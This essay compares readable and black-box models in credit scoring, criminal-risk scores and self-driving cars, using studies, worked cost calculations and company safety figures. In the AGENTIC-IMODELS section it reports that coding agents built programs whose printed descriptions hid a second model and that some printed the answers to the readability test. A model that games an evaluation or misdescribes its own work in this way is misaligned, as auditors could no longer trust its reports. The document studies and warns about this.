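| Warehouse routes at FM Logistic | 10.4% more efficient | Routing program |
| Dividing up calculations when training Gemini | Calculations 23% faster, training time 1% shorter | Readable rule that helps train a black-box model |
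| Correcting errors in DNA sequences | 30% fewer errors in detecting variants | Improved neural network |
| Planning flows in a power grid | Workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14% | Improved neural network |
| One of the largest models at Klarna, a payments company | Training speed doubled | Improved neural network |
| Molecular simulation at Schrödinger, a drug-discovery software company | About four times faster | Faster machine-learned model |

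The readable systems in the table are weaker evidence than the scheduler about the effects of competition. FM Logistic's program, for example, improved on an already heavily optimised routing solution, but Google doesn't report comparing it with a neural network. Such improvements are useful to anyone who already relies on readable code, but they don't show that a company using a network would switch.

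Customers who wanted predictions from complicated data often used AlphaEvolve to build better statistical models. The advertising company WPP searched for new model designs to predict how well campaigns would perform. Coolblue, an online retailer, ended up forecasting demand with a combination of several regression models. A single regression can be readable, but a combination of many is harder to follow. Although AlphaEvolve writes code, these companies used it to improve trained models, presumably because they did not expect a short rule to predict as well.

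Some customers did value being able to read the result. An executive at qBraid, a quantum computing company, praised AlphaEvolve for returning a design that his team could "read, verify, and understand". According to InfoQ, financial regulation required Klarna to make its training exactly reproducible, but a neural network can meet that requirement without anyone understanding how it makes decisions.

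Checking a design can also be easier than understanding it. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit for its next AI chips that Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, called counterintuitive. An earlier circuit change by AlphaEvolve had to pass tests confirming that the circuit still did the same calculation. Engineers can check a circuit this way because they know exactly what it should compute. Medical advice has no such specification, so people checking a program that gives it would depend more on being able to follow the program.

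AlphaEvolve also makes black-box models more competitive. The rule that shortened Gemini's training reduced the cost of building the kind of model that transparent artifacts are supposed to replace. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, a paper from August 2026, describes a similar case, in which OpenEvolve produced a small program that selects which stored results a language model should keep after processing a prompt, so that the model needs less memory. People can read that program, but its purpose is to make a black-box model cheaper to run. As such improvements accumulate, a company saves less by replacing the model with a transparent artifact.

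## Credit, insurance and criminal-risk scores: a small gap and a copying problem

Google's job scheduler used four numbers. A bank deciding on a loan uses a few dozen, such as the applicant's debts and the age of their oldest account, and a court's risk score can use more than a hundred. The data still fit in a table with one row per person, and readable models come closer to the accuracy of black boxes on tables than on almost any other kind of data. Many customers still use opaque products, partly because these are sometimes more accurate, particularly with a lot of data, and partly because a readable rule is easy to copy and therefore hard to sell.

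### Scorecards and additive models

A scorecard gives an applicant points for each fact about them and adds the points up. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, built a model out of small scorecards, using about 10,000 applications for credit secured on the applicant's home. One input is an external risk rating, on which higher is safer. An applicant rated below 64 gets 1.80 points, one rated from 64 to 70 gets 1.02, and one rated 81 or above gets −1.09. In an ordinary scorecard, the points from all the inputs make a total s, and a standard formula turns that total into a probability of default:

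p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A total of 0 means a 50% risk, and a total of 1 means 73%. A rejected applicant can see which facts led to the rejection and how much each one contributed.

Cutting an input into ranges like this is called binning. It lets the risk rise steeply in one range and hardly at all in another, which a single weight per input cannot do. An additive model generalizes this by giving each input a curve of any shape and adding up the curves' heights. A reader can study each curve separately, and the lender can require a curve to only rise or only fall, so that an extra missed payment never makes an applicant look safer.

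A purely additive model cannot represent combined effects, such as a debt that is risky only for people who have just opened several accounts. Boosted trees, the usual black-box model for data in tables, find such effects automatically. They consist of hundreds of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. XGBoost and CatBoost are popular programs for building them.

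### How far readable models trail

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), which called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She argued that simple and complex methods usually perform about equally when the inputs are meaningful and well prepared. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, which used records going back to the 1890s, the methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed version of the data. Much larger gains came from reading the models to find and fix errors in the data, which is hard to do with a black box.

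Rudin did not claim that this holds everywhere. She accepted that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, though she thought researchers could make those networks more interpretable. She also wrote that she had never encountered a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. This is one researcher's experience, and she specialises in interpretable models, so it needs checking against other people's data.

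In 2018, FICO, the company behind the main US credit score, held a competition with Google and several universities to build a black-box model of loan default and then explain it. Rudin's team found that the methods they tried, from classical statistics to neural networks, differed by less than 1% in accuracy. They decided that the problem did not need a black box and submitted a readable additive model. It did not win the main competition, but FICO gave it a separate Recognition Award.

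Researchers usually compare credit models by AUC. This is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Chen and colleagues report these results on FICO's data:

| Model | AUC with the original inputs | AUC with binned inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (one weight per input) | 0.771 | 0.801 |
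| XGBoost | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Best neural network | 0.764 | 0.800 |
| Two-layer additive model | not applicable | 0.806 |

The additive model's lead is small compared with the variation between test samples, which was about 0.03. XGBoost beat logistic regression by about 0.01 AUC with the original inputs, but the difference disappeared when the inputs were binned. Much of XGBoost's advantage evidently came from capturing the shape of each input's effect, which a scorecard can also represent.

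Extreme simplicity did reduce accuracy. *AI Explainability 360* (2021), a paper on an IBM software toolkit, describes a competition entry short enough to memorise, with just two rules of three conditions each. It was right 72% of the time, compared with about 74% for the best model. A points system that fit on one page would have matched the best model's accuracy.

FICO's data are an easy test for readable models, however, because they cover only about 10,000 people and 23 inputs, all of them already meaningful, and about half the applicants defaulted. Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026), in *PaMIR*, collected 19 public datasets on defaults, with 1.24 million rows in total. On one set of 150,000 US borrowers, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.697 and boosted trees had 0.800. The two performed almost equally well on some other datasets, and when few loans had known outcomes. All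 five researchers work for zypl.ai, a vendor with a commercial interest in credit models, but their code is public, so anyone can repeat the comparison.

A ten-point difference is too large to call a myth. Some of it may come from using plain logistic regression as the comparison, since a binned scorecard is more flexible, and binning improved performance by three points on FICO's data. But the FICO results give no reason to think binning would recover all ten.

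Better data can matter as much as the choice of model. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) compares an ordinary logistic regression with a version that represents a borrower's daily behaviour as a curve over time. The daily version reached an AUC of 0.8996, against 0.8902 for the ordinary regression and 0.8940 for XGBoost, though its lead over XGBoost was not statistically significant. With only month-end figures, its AUC fell to 0.8920 and it no longer clearly beat the ordinary regression. The improvement therefore came mainly from the daily data, which a lender could use while keeping a model that people can read.

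Black-box models are improving too. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, tested 33 methods on 14 loan-default datasets. The strongest results came from networks such as TabPFN-3, which is trained on a huge number of mostly artificial tables and can then make predictions on a new table without further training. It averaged an AUC of 0.764, compared with 0.750 for CatBoost, a boosted-tree model. The new networks gained most on small samples, where logistic regression had come closest to boosted trees. A readable model that has caught up with boosted trees may therefore be behind the best black-box model again, by about 0.01 AUC.

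Most of these studies train and test models on random splits of one set of old loans. In practice, a loan takes months or years to go bad, so a lender always has to train its model on earlier customers than the ones it scores. Liashkov and colleagues cite the statistician David Hand, who argued that apparent gains from better methods are often smaller than the uncertainty from changing populations and from the design of the test. A one-point lead on old loans may disappear in a recession, though a ten-point lead would probably persist at least in part.

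### Coding agents as model builders

A frontier language model competes poorly with conventional models here if it has to make the predictions itself. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 entire tables in a single prompt, with no tools. On 11 small datasets, it closed about 42% of the accuracy gap between always guessing the most common answer and using the best conventional method. It got worse as they added columns, and with 16 or more it usually did no better than guessing. With tools, it could have written a program that trained a conventional model. In this field, even a company that owns a frontier model has a good reason to prefer design-time use, although the resulting program may be a black box.

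Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, asked coding agents to write readable programs of this kind. Claude Code and Codex repeatedly edited a program that learns to predict a number from a table, and after each edit they received scores for accuracy on 65 datasets and for readability. To measure readability, the researchers gave GPT-4o, a language model, the program's printed description and asked questions about it. For example, given the description y = 2.98a + 1.97b + 0.01, GPT-4o would have to work out that the program predicts 5.97 when a is 2 and b is 0. FICO had judged its competition in a similar way. It gave data scientists the explanations without the predictions and asked them to work out what the model would predict, with 70% of the marks for accuracy and 30% for speed.

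The agents produced 467 programs, which the researchers ranked together with 16 existing methods. The best-known program, HingeEBM, had an average rank of 0.19 on a scale where 0 is best and 1 is worst, just behind an earlier version of TabPFN at 0.16. Those ranks are equivalent to roughly 92nd and 77th place out of 483. HingeEBM scored 71% on the readability questions, and TabPFN scored 17%. Taken at face value, the ranks mean that the agents had nearly eliminated the accuracy gap.

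But HingeEBM does not print everything it computes. It first fits a model made of straight segments, then trains a second model on the first one's errors and adds the two predictions. The printed description leaves out the second model and reduces the first to a single straight line per input. Singh and colleagues give an example in which an input's true effect is 1.5 per unit above zero and 0.3 per unit below it, but the printed equation gives a slope of 1.54 everywhere. If the input fell from 0 to −2, a reader would expect the prediction to fall by about 3, when the true fall is 0.6.

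The researchers describe this design openly, and anyone who opened the code would find the second model. That model is also additive, so a patient reader could perhaps follow the whole program from graphs, but the score of 0.71 does not measure whether a reader could do so. The score fell to 0.50 when a newer language model, GPT-5.4, judged the same program. GPT-5.4 was generally stricter than GPT-4o, often because it declined to answer when the description lacked the information, while GPT-4o guessed. Some other programs printed the answers to the test questions.

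Among the ten programs that Singh and colleagues single out, the two best with no hidden part in their descriptions ranked 0.48 and 0.49, with readability scores of 0.76 and 0.78. The most readable existing methods, such as ordinary linear regression, ranked 0.60 or worse and scored at most 0.69. The agents therefore improved on older readable models, but even these programs stayed far behind TabPFN. Ranks don't show the size of the differences, so a program could fall many places by being slightly less accurate on every dataset.

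These results are hard to apply to lending. The tests involved predicting quantities, not defaults, and nobody tried to read the programs. The researchers also limited each dataset to 1,000 examples. That probably made the readable programs look better by comparison, because a short formula stops improving once it has enough data, as the readable chess evaluation by Poesia and Sampaio did. The loan data with the ten-point gap had 150 times as many rows.

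The hidden second model is a useful warning for the proposal to have frontier models write transparent artifacts. The agents had to satisfy two scores, and several found that one model could make the predictions while a simpler one supplied the description. An auditor should therefore read or test the code that makes the decisions rather than rely on the summary it prints about itself.

### What a small gap costs a lender

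A hypothetical lender has 100,000 applicants, of whom 5,000 would default. It lends $10,000 to each of the 80,000 who look safest. A repaid loan earns $600 and a default loses $6,000.

To turn AUC into money, suppose the risk scores of good and bad borrowers follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is

d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. An AUC of 0.80 puts the centres 1.19 apart. The lender sets its cut-off so that 80% of applicants pass, and the curves then determine how many future defaulters get through. Each extra defaulter takes the place of a good borrower, so the mistake costs $6,600.

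| AUC | Defaults among 80,000 loans | Extra cost compared with an AUC of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.800 | 1,969 | none |
| 0.790 | 2,058 | $0.6 million |
| 0.697 | 2,813 | $5.6 million |

At an AUC of 0.80, the lender makes about $35 million before overheads. A one-point gap costs it less than 2% of that. The ten-point gap from the US loan data would cost about 16%, and few lenders would accept that voluntarily.

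These costs are ΔV in the inequality for a deployer's choice. The saving on running costs (ΔC) is close to zero, because boosted trees are nearly as cheap to run as a scorecard. The lender would have to recover the $0.6 million elsewhere, perhaps by not needing staff to validate and explain a black box, or by reducing the risk of a legal dispute over a rejected application. Those savings could plausibly cover a one-point gap, but not a ten-point one.

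Competition makes the small gap more expensive. If a rival with a better model turns away some risky applicants whom the scorecard lender would accept, those applicants will go to the scorecard lender instead. Suppose this raises the share of future defaulters among its applicants from 5% to 5.5%. With the scorecard's AUC still 0.79, the lender would have about 2,280 defaults, and the extra cost would rise from $0.6 million to about $2.1 million.

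The calculation also leaves out bank regulation. Baesens and colleagues explain that estimates of default risk affect how much capital a bank must hold and how much it sets aside for future losses, so accuracy is worth more than the loan losses it prevents. But a bank's supervisor must accept a model before the bank can use it for those purposes, and an opaque model may be harder to get accepted.

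### What lenders and insurers use

Lenders use both readable and black-box models. According to Baesens and colleagues, linear and logistic models remain important references for regulators and the industry. Lenders whose main goal is accuracy usually choose boosted trees and add a method that explains each decision afterwards, typically by estimating how much each input contributed to the score. The lender gets the accuracy of the black box and can still give rejected applicants reasons.

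Those reasons can be confusing or wrong. Chen and colleagues describe a credit report that lists a consumer's low use of credit as a strength and having fewer than five accounts as a risk. The consumer cannot tell whether to borrow more or less. Rudin objects more generally that if an explanation always matched the black box, the lender could use the explanation as the model instead. If it matches only 90% of the time, it is wrong for one applicant in ten, and nobody can tell which applicants those are.

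The Spanish bank BBVA tried something closer to Rudin's alternative. Unceta and Nin (2018), in *Towards Global Explanations for Credit Risk Scoring*, trained a black-box model, ran it on many cases and fitted an interpretable model to its outputs. The bank then put the copy into production and used the black box only to create it. This is design-time use in an ordinary commercial setting, years before language models could write such a copy. Unceta and Nin say that the copies kept good overall accuracy. They made them for compliance, because explanations of individual decisions used transformed inputs that did not satisfy the rules.

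Other firms have made explainability part of the product. Chen and colleagues name the credit bureau Equifax, which offers a system called NeuroDecision, and the bank Wells Fargo, which has described its own additive models. Both companies keep their models secret, so an applicant cannot follow the calculation, though the companies' own staff and a regulator may be able to.

Insurance pricing is similar. Actuaries often have to file their pricing models with a regulator for approval, and many still use generalised linear and additive models, which are close relatives of the scorecard. The insurer's own managers also approve a readable model more easily. Companies might therefore want some readability even if the law didn't require it, as Google did for its scheduler, but it is hard to tell how much.

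In lending, much of the demand seems to come from the law, because lenders have to tell rejected applicants why they were refused. Chen and colleagues contrast lending with direct marketing and trading, where banks can use models without explaining decisions to anyone. A bank has similar staff and data for all three activities, so the legal duty is a likely reason for the difference. But lenders can often meet that duty by attaching an explanation to a black box. Rudin complains that European data protection law likewise requires an explanation without making clear whether it must be accurate. The law has therefore created demand for explanations, and readable models meet only part of it.

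A scorecard also cannot use some information directly. *Explaining text data by bridging interpretable models and LLMs* notes that rule lists and similar models do well on tables but struggle with text. A lender might learn something from a business plan or the descriptions on a bank statement. It could use a language model to turn the text into a few columns for the scorecard, but part of the decision would then depend on a black box again. This is a mild form of the generality gap, because lenders have managed without such information for decades.

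### A rule that anyone can copy

Courts in the United States use risk scores to help decide who gets bail or parole. One widely used product is COMPAS, for which local authorities pay a licence fee. It uses more than 130 factors, and its formula is a trade secret. Rudin compares it with this rule list, which predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest.
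- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A free program called CORELS produced the list. It looks for the rules with the smallest value of

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ sets the price of an extra rule. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), the paper that introduced CORELS, sets λ at 0.005, so a rule has to correct at least 0.5% of cases to earn its place. The program can also prove that no better list exists for the data and conditions it was given. On records from Broward County in Florida, its lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%. Results varied by almost two percentage points between test samples, so the two were effectively equal.

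Neither COMPAS nor the short list is very accurate. Whether someone gets arrested depends heavily on things that no questionnaire records, such as where the police patrol, and a more complicated formula cannot recover the missing information. The short list was no fairer than COMPAS, and both wrongly predicted arrest more often for Black people than for white people. Readers can at least see that the list relies on earlier offences, which might explain the disparity, and argue about whether courts should use those offences.

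COMPAS is a different sort of black box from a neural network. Experts designed it from surveys, and Rudin infers from its documentation that people could interpret it if its owner published the formula. It shows that an opaque product can keep its customers even when an equally accurate rule is free, but it isn't an example of a neural network beating a readable model.

Appropriability is economists' term for how much of the profit from a product its maker can keep rather than lose to copiers. Suppose it costs $300,000 to develop and check a rule list that would save each of 50 counties $20,000 a year in licence fees. Together the counties would save $1 million a year, so the list is worth developing. But it fits on an index card, and once one county has it, the others can copy it from a court document. The developer therefore cannot charge much for it and may never recover the $300,000.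 A company with a secret formula can charge all 50 counties every year, and it can afford salespeople and software that fits into the courts' existing systems. Rudin wrote that she saw no clear business model for the simple list.

The company that sells a score also loses little when the score is wrong. Rudin gives the example of typing mistakes. If a clerk gets 1% of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance of containing at least one error. A defendant may spend longer in jail as a result, but the vendor loses nothing. Because most of the harm falls on outsiders, ΔL in the inequality stays small and the vendor has little reason to prefer a short form.

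The same problem can discourage a company from releasing a readable model it already has. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), an earlier paper by Rudin's team on their competition entry, says it is unclear whether FICO would want to release such a model even if one exists. FICO publishes the weights of five broad categories in its score, such as 35% for payment history, but not the formula. Publishing a full scorecard would help consumers, but also anyone who wanted to sell a cheaper imitation.

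Some businesses avoid the copying problem by selling the tool that produces the rule, which is harder to copy than the rule itself. Google charges for AlphaEvolve, and customers can read the programs it writes but can't reproduce the tool. A company called Interpretable AI sells software for building decision trees. Rudin was unimpressed because the performance figures she had seen were often no better than those of a free method from 1984. A better tool would be easier to charge for, but it would still compete with free software such as CORELS.

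Data are harder to copy than formulas. A lender that copied a bureau's scorecard would still need the bureau's records to use it, so Equifax could in principle publish its formulas and keep charging for reports. It keeps them secret anyway, perhaps because other bureaus hold similar records. Sellers can also earn money from maintenance, since borrowers change and a scorecard needs refitting every few years. A lender may prefer to pay the people who built the scorecard for this. Data give sellers of criminal-risk scores less protection, since a court already has the defendant's age and record.

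Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public, with universities and charities doing much of the work. She also proposes banning black boxes in some high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how well readable methods do on the same task. The ban would probably cover COMPAS. It would not stop a lender from using boosted trees on data like those of the 150,000 US borrowers unless somebody first built a scorecard that closed the ten-point gap. Few people would currently earn much by trying to build one.

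## Self-driving cars: end-to-end networks against inspectable layers

Unlike lenders, makers of self-driving cars have to work with camera images, which readable models handle badly, so they use neural networks for at least part of the job. They disagree about how much readable structure to keep around those networks. Tesla removed nearly all of its handwritten driving rules in 2024. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, and Aurora, which builds self-driving trucks, kept more structure and argue publicly that safety depends on it.

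### Two ways to build a driver

A modular system divides driving into stages. Perception turns sensor data into a description of the scene, such as a cyclist 20 metres ahead moving at 15 km/h. Prediction estimates where the cyclist will go. Planning chooses a path for the car, and written rules can forbid some paths, such as any that cross a stop line on red. Control software then turns the path into steering and braking. Engineers can read what passes from each stage to the next and add checks there.

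An end-to-end system replaces these stages with one network that turns camera images into steering and speed. Developers train it on recordings of people driving until its output resembles what the drivers did. The network may represent the cyclist, but not necessarily in a form people can read.

The difference between modular and end-to-end systems matters most after a mistake. *AI Transparency* (Bagnell, 2024), a post by one of Aurora's founders, gives the example of a vehicle that fails to move off at a green light. In a modular system, engineers can check whether it missed the light, misread the colour, expected another car to run a red light, or perceived everything correctly and decided badly, and then repair that part. With an end-to-end network, Bagnell argues, they can only find more training data, retrain and hope that this fixes the problem.

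He also argues that readable stages need far less testing. Suppose engineers want to cover 50 views of a traffic light and 200 patterns of surrounding traffic. Covering the two separately takes 250 tests, while covering every combination takes 10,000. The saving shrinks when the two interact, as when a lorry hides half the light.

Modular systems are only partly transparent, because their stages contain networks. Engineers can see that the perception network classified a light as red, but often not why. Bagnell accepts this limit and compares the system to a person who can say they thought the light was red but can't explain the error.

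Dividing the work can also discard information. Urmson (2024), in *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, describes a driver in the next lane who slows slightly, perhaps to make room. An end-to-end network can use anything in the image, but a planner that receives only that car's position and speed from perception may miss subtler cues, such as the driver's glance.

### Tesla's switch

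Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), requires the owner to watch the road. When its chief executive, Elon Musk, demonstrated version 12 in August 2023, he said that version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++ code and that version 12 had "basically none of that", as InsideEVs reported. In its January 2024 release notes, Tesla claimed only that a single network had replaced those lines for driving on city streets, according to *End-to-End*, an article on the Chinese car-technology site 42how. Futu's *特斯拉大裁员后的豪赌!FSD v12价值几何?* says that a little over 2,000 lines of rules remained, a press figure that Tesla has not confirmed. Highway driving relied on written rules until the end of September 2024, according to Fortune (2025).

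End-to-end networks were attractive because engineers would no longer have to write a rule for every situation. In the demonstration, the car handled a roundabout although no line of code described one. It also slowed at a stop sign but rolled over the line without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's driving software, said that only 0.5% of people stop fully. A network trained to drive like people will learn that habit too, unless its makers intervene.

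Tesla does not release the data that would show whether the switch improved the driving. The best substitute is a website where volunteers log each time they take over from the software. They count a takeover as critical if safety required it, as opposed to annoyance or discomfort. Roth, in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, a personal blog post, takes the build with the most data from each major version:

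| FSD build | What chose the car's path in cities | Miles per critical takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 10.12.2 | Mostly written rules | 128 |
| 11.4.4 | Mostly written rules | 208 |
| 12.6.4 | Network | 209 |
| 13.2.9 | Network | 395 |
| 14.2.2.5 | Network | 1,051 |

The rules were still improving when Tesla dropped them, and the first network version was no better on this measure. An earlier build of version 12 did slightly worse, averaging 181 miles between critical takeovers, according to figures Electrek published. Those figures cover 24,000 miles of driving and about 130 critical takeovers, so chance alone could change the result by about 15%. A larger problem is that the volunteers choose where to drive and judge for themselves which takeovers were critical.

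Paid testers found version 12 far from ready to drive alone. AMCI Testing (2024) drove version 12.5 for more than 1,000 miles and had to intervene over 75 times, about once every 13 miles. The firm didn't test an older version for comparison, so we can't tell from its result whether the network had helped. CCJ's *Tesla’s Full Self-Driving shows progress but safety and navigation concerns linger* describes a later evaluation in which AMCI found the software much improved but still prone to choosing wrong routes.

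Stockfish's network beat the old formula from the start. Tesla seems to have given up its rules for a design it expected to improve faster, and the figures since then fit that expectation, showing a fivefold gain between versions 12 and 14. But Tesla also had more data by then, and the versions did not all run on the same computers because it had split its software between older and newer cars. Nobody knows how much the rules would have improved with the same investment.

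In 2024, XPeng, Li Auto and Huawei in China all announced systems they called "end-to-end", a term 42how describes as the industry's buzzword of that year. Wayve in Britain and Waabi in Canada also build end-to-end networks. But some engineers use the label for any system they can train as a whole, even one with separate, readable stages. Torc, a truck company, says its software combines end-to-end learning with "verifiable AI".

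### What Waymo and Aurora kept

Waymo has moved in the same direction as Tesla, but not as far. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says the company once used separate models to detect pedestrians, track cars and read traffic lights, but that this became impossible to maintain as the system grew. Waymo now relies on a few large networks. It objects to using a single one because people would then struggle to understand how the car makes decisions.

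Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains a compromise between end-to-end networks and inspectable layers. Networks combine data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. They pass on readable descriptions of objects and roads, along with embeddings, which are lists of learned numbers with no predefined meaning. Waymo trains the whole system together. The embeddings carry whatever the readable descriptions leave out, and outsiders can't tell how much of the driving depends on them.

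A separate validation layer in the car then checks each path the networks propose against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks those that fail. Waymo says this layer is also AI-based and uses reinforcement learning and reasoning "inspired by Generative AI". People can read the traffic laws the layer enforces, but they may not be able to see how it decides that a path would break them.

Aurora's design has a more clearly readable check. As Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, explains, the software generates many possible paths several times a second, ranks them and follows the best. It learns the ranking from expert drivers. Each path gets a reward r, and training adjusts the rewards so that the paths the experts actually took become the most probable, where

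probability of a path = e^r / (sum of e^r over all the proposed paths)

Suppose a truck reaches a stop sign on an empty road and considers three paths. If most drivers in the recordings rolled through, rolling might have a reward of 2, stopping at the line 1.5 and stopping far too early 0. The probabilities are then 57%, 35% and 8%, so the truck would roll through. If a written rule removes every path without a full stop, stopping at the line becomes the best option.

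Aurora calls such rules invariants. Urmson, its chief executive, points out that the Texas traffic code already contains many of them. They are also useful for events too rare to learn from recordings, such as a car coming the wrong way down a motorway. He predicts that companies with purely end-to-end systems will have to keep adding code to correct their networks' output, and that none of these systems will stay end-to-end in practice. If Futu's figure of 2,000 remaining lines of code is right, Tesla's system was never entirely end-to-end.

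Bagnell writes that Aurora built and extensively tested fully end-to-end systems. Waymo says it tried them too, and Srikanth Thirumalai, a vice president there, told Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that they could not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. These tests could be the most relevant evidence, because each company could have compared the designs on its own vehicles, but neither has published scores. Axios also notes that Waymo's argument protects its head start, since stricter standards would hold back newer rivals.

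### How far each company has got

Waymo is well ahead. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) reports that its taxis were in 15 US cities in November 2026. The company says it drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. State data in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) show that it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, although its cars were empty for nearly half their miles.

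Waymo publishes these crash rates per million miles, next to its estimate for human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome (company figures) | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Independent researchers broadly agree. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had 64 crashes that a person would normally report to the police, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. It also had 81% fewer injury crashes. Its crash rate was only 35% lower than human drivers' in San Francisco and was 4% higher in Austin, though the Austin sample was small.

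Tesla started its robotaxi service in June 2025 with supervisors in the cars. In December 2026 it claimed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, found it unclear whether this total includes supervised driving. A tracking website counts about 1,300 vehicles, mostly in Texas and Florida. Some are Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. IIHS could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because the other companies do not report their driverless mileage.

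Aurora's business is much smaller and not yet profitable. It launched a second generation of driverless trucks in July 2026 and, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes*, expected to have about 200 trucks by late in the year and 1,000 by the end of 2027. It also expected to be earning revenue at a rate of $80 million a year by the end of 2026. RTTNews' *Aurora Innovation, Inc. Q3 Loss Widens* (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $3 million and a loss of $234 million.

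### What explains Waymo's lead?

Waymo's cars differ from Tesla's in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the value of readable layers. Waymo uses lidar, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies on cameras. Waymo also began in 2009 and expanded one city at a time. Its list of lessons starts with sensors and maps and ends with driverless experience, which the company says has no substitute. A car with an end-to-end network might have done as well with Waymo's sensors and gradual rollout.

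Inspectable layers may have helped companies get permission to operate. Waymo and Aurora both present regulators with a safety case, a formal argument that a vehicle is safe enough to drive without a person. Waymo (2023) says this should include an explanation of the system as well as test results. A system with separate parts is easier to explain. But requirements vary widely between US states, and most of Tesla's robotaxis operate in places with fewer restrictions. In Europe, where Tesla's FSD still has a human supervisor, Tesla's *Article 39* evidence page relies on driving statistics and tests on fixed routes in six cities. Tesla acknowledges on that page that owners choose when to switch the system on, which could distort the statistics.

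A readable structure also does not protect a company from California's regulator if the company's cars drive unsafely. In November 2026 the regulator barred Waymo from the state's freeways after three of its cars drove into a construction zone and another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. Sega's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper report, adds that similar incidents occurred in May. Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market. The regulator was responding to what the cars did, though being able to trace the fault might help Waymo return sooner, which would be a commercial benefit.

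Insurers also seem to care mainly about results. The reinsurer Swiss Re collaborated on part of Waymo's safety research, according to Quartz (2026), and that research concerns crashes. Waymo published its architecture in December 2025, after its cars had killed pets, and Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, read this as an attempt to build public trust. Waymo evidently thought openness might help, but there is no sign that passengers choose Waymo for its validation layer.

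In the inequality for a deployer's choice, the trust premium (T) looks small, but avoided losses (ΔL) are large because a driverless company pays for its own crashes and can lose its permits. There were no comparable losses in chess. Driverless companies therefore have a commercial reason to keep whatever prevents crashes, and if readable checks prevent crashes, those checks should survive competition.

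The commercial benefit of doing without maps and extra sensors is also large. Roth argues that Waymo must prepare each new city, while Tesla could make its fleet driverless with a software update once FSD is reliable enough. He says Tesla sells about 1.8 million cars a year. By his estimate, FSD is still far from reliable enough. Waymo removed its safety drivers when its cars were driving about 30,000 city miles between takeovers, while FSD was at 1,950 miles per critical takeover in June 2026. Most of the commercial benefit comes from cheap hardware and wide coverage, and a mapless, camera-only car could in principle have readable layers too.

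Trucks may allow a fairer comparison. Waabi and Volvo are testing on the route between Dallas and Houston, which Aurora chose for its own launch. If Waabi's end-to-end trucks start carrying freight there without drivers, the two designs will operate on the same road under the same state law. Even then, it will take years to tell whether their crash rates differ, because serious crashes are rare.

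### A learned driver with a readable veto

Aurora's design, in which a network proposes actions and written rules forbid some of them, suggests how competition might divide a system into learned and inspectable parts. Urmson expects learned systems to outperform hand-engineered ones as computing gets cheaper. Engineers would then have little reason to write rules for ordinary driving, which the network would handle better, but good reason to keep a few for actions that must never happen. They could still inspect those rules, but no longer the part of the system that decides how to drive.

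A veto is useful because an auditor can confirm that the truck will never choose a path through a light it has identified as red, even if the network proposes one. But this guarantee depends on another network identifying the light correctly. A rule against entering construction zones would not have stopped Waymo's cars if they had failed to recognise the zone. A veto also doesn't ensure that any of the remaining paths are good. If it rejects every path, the vehicle needs a fallback, and stopping in a fast lane can be as dangerous as the action the rule forbade.

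Suppose a network proposes ten dangerous paths in every million miles and a written check blocks nine of them. If the check also rejects a safe path every 1,000 miles, it will cause 1,000 needless interventions over the same distance, including some hard braking with traffic behind. Engineers can loosen the check, but it may then miss more dangerous paths.

This falls well short of the proposal to deploy only readable systems, because the network still drives and people have to trust it within the rules' limits. Competition could also lead companies to replace the rule-based veto with a learned check, and Waymo's validation layer already uses AI. If a learned check blocked the same nine paths with only 100 needless interventions, passengers would get a smoother ride and a company using the rules would have a reason to switch.

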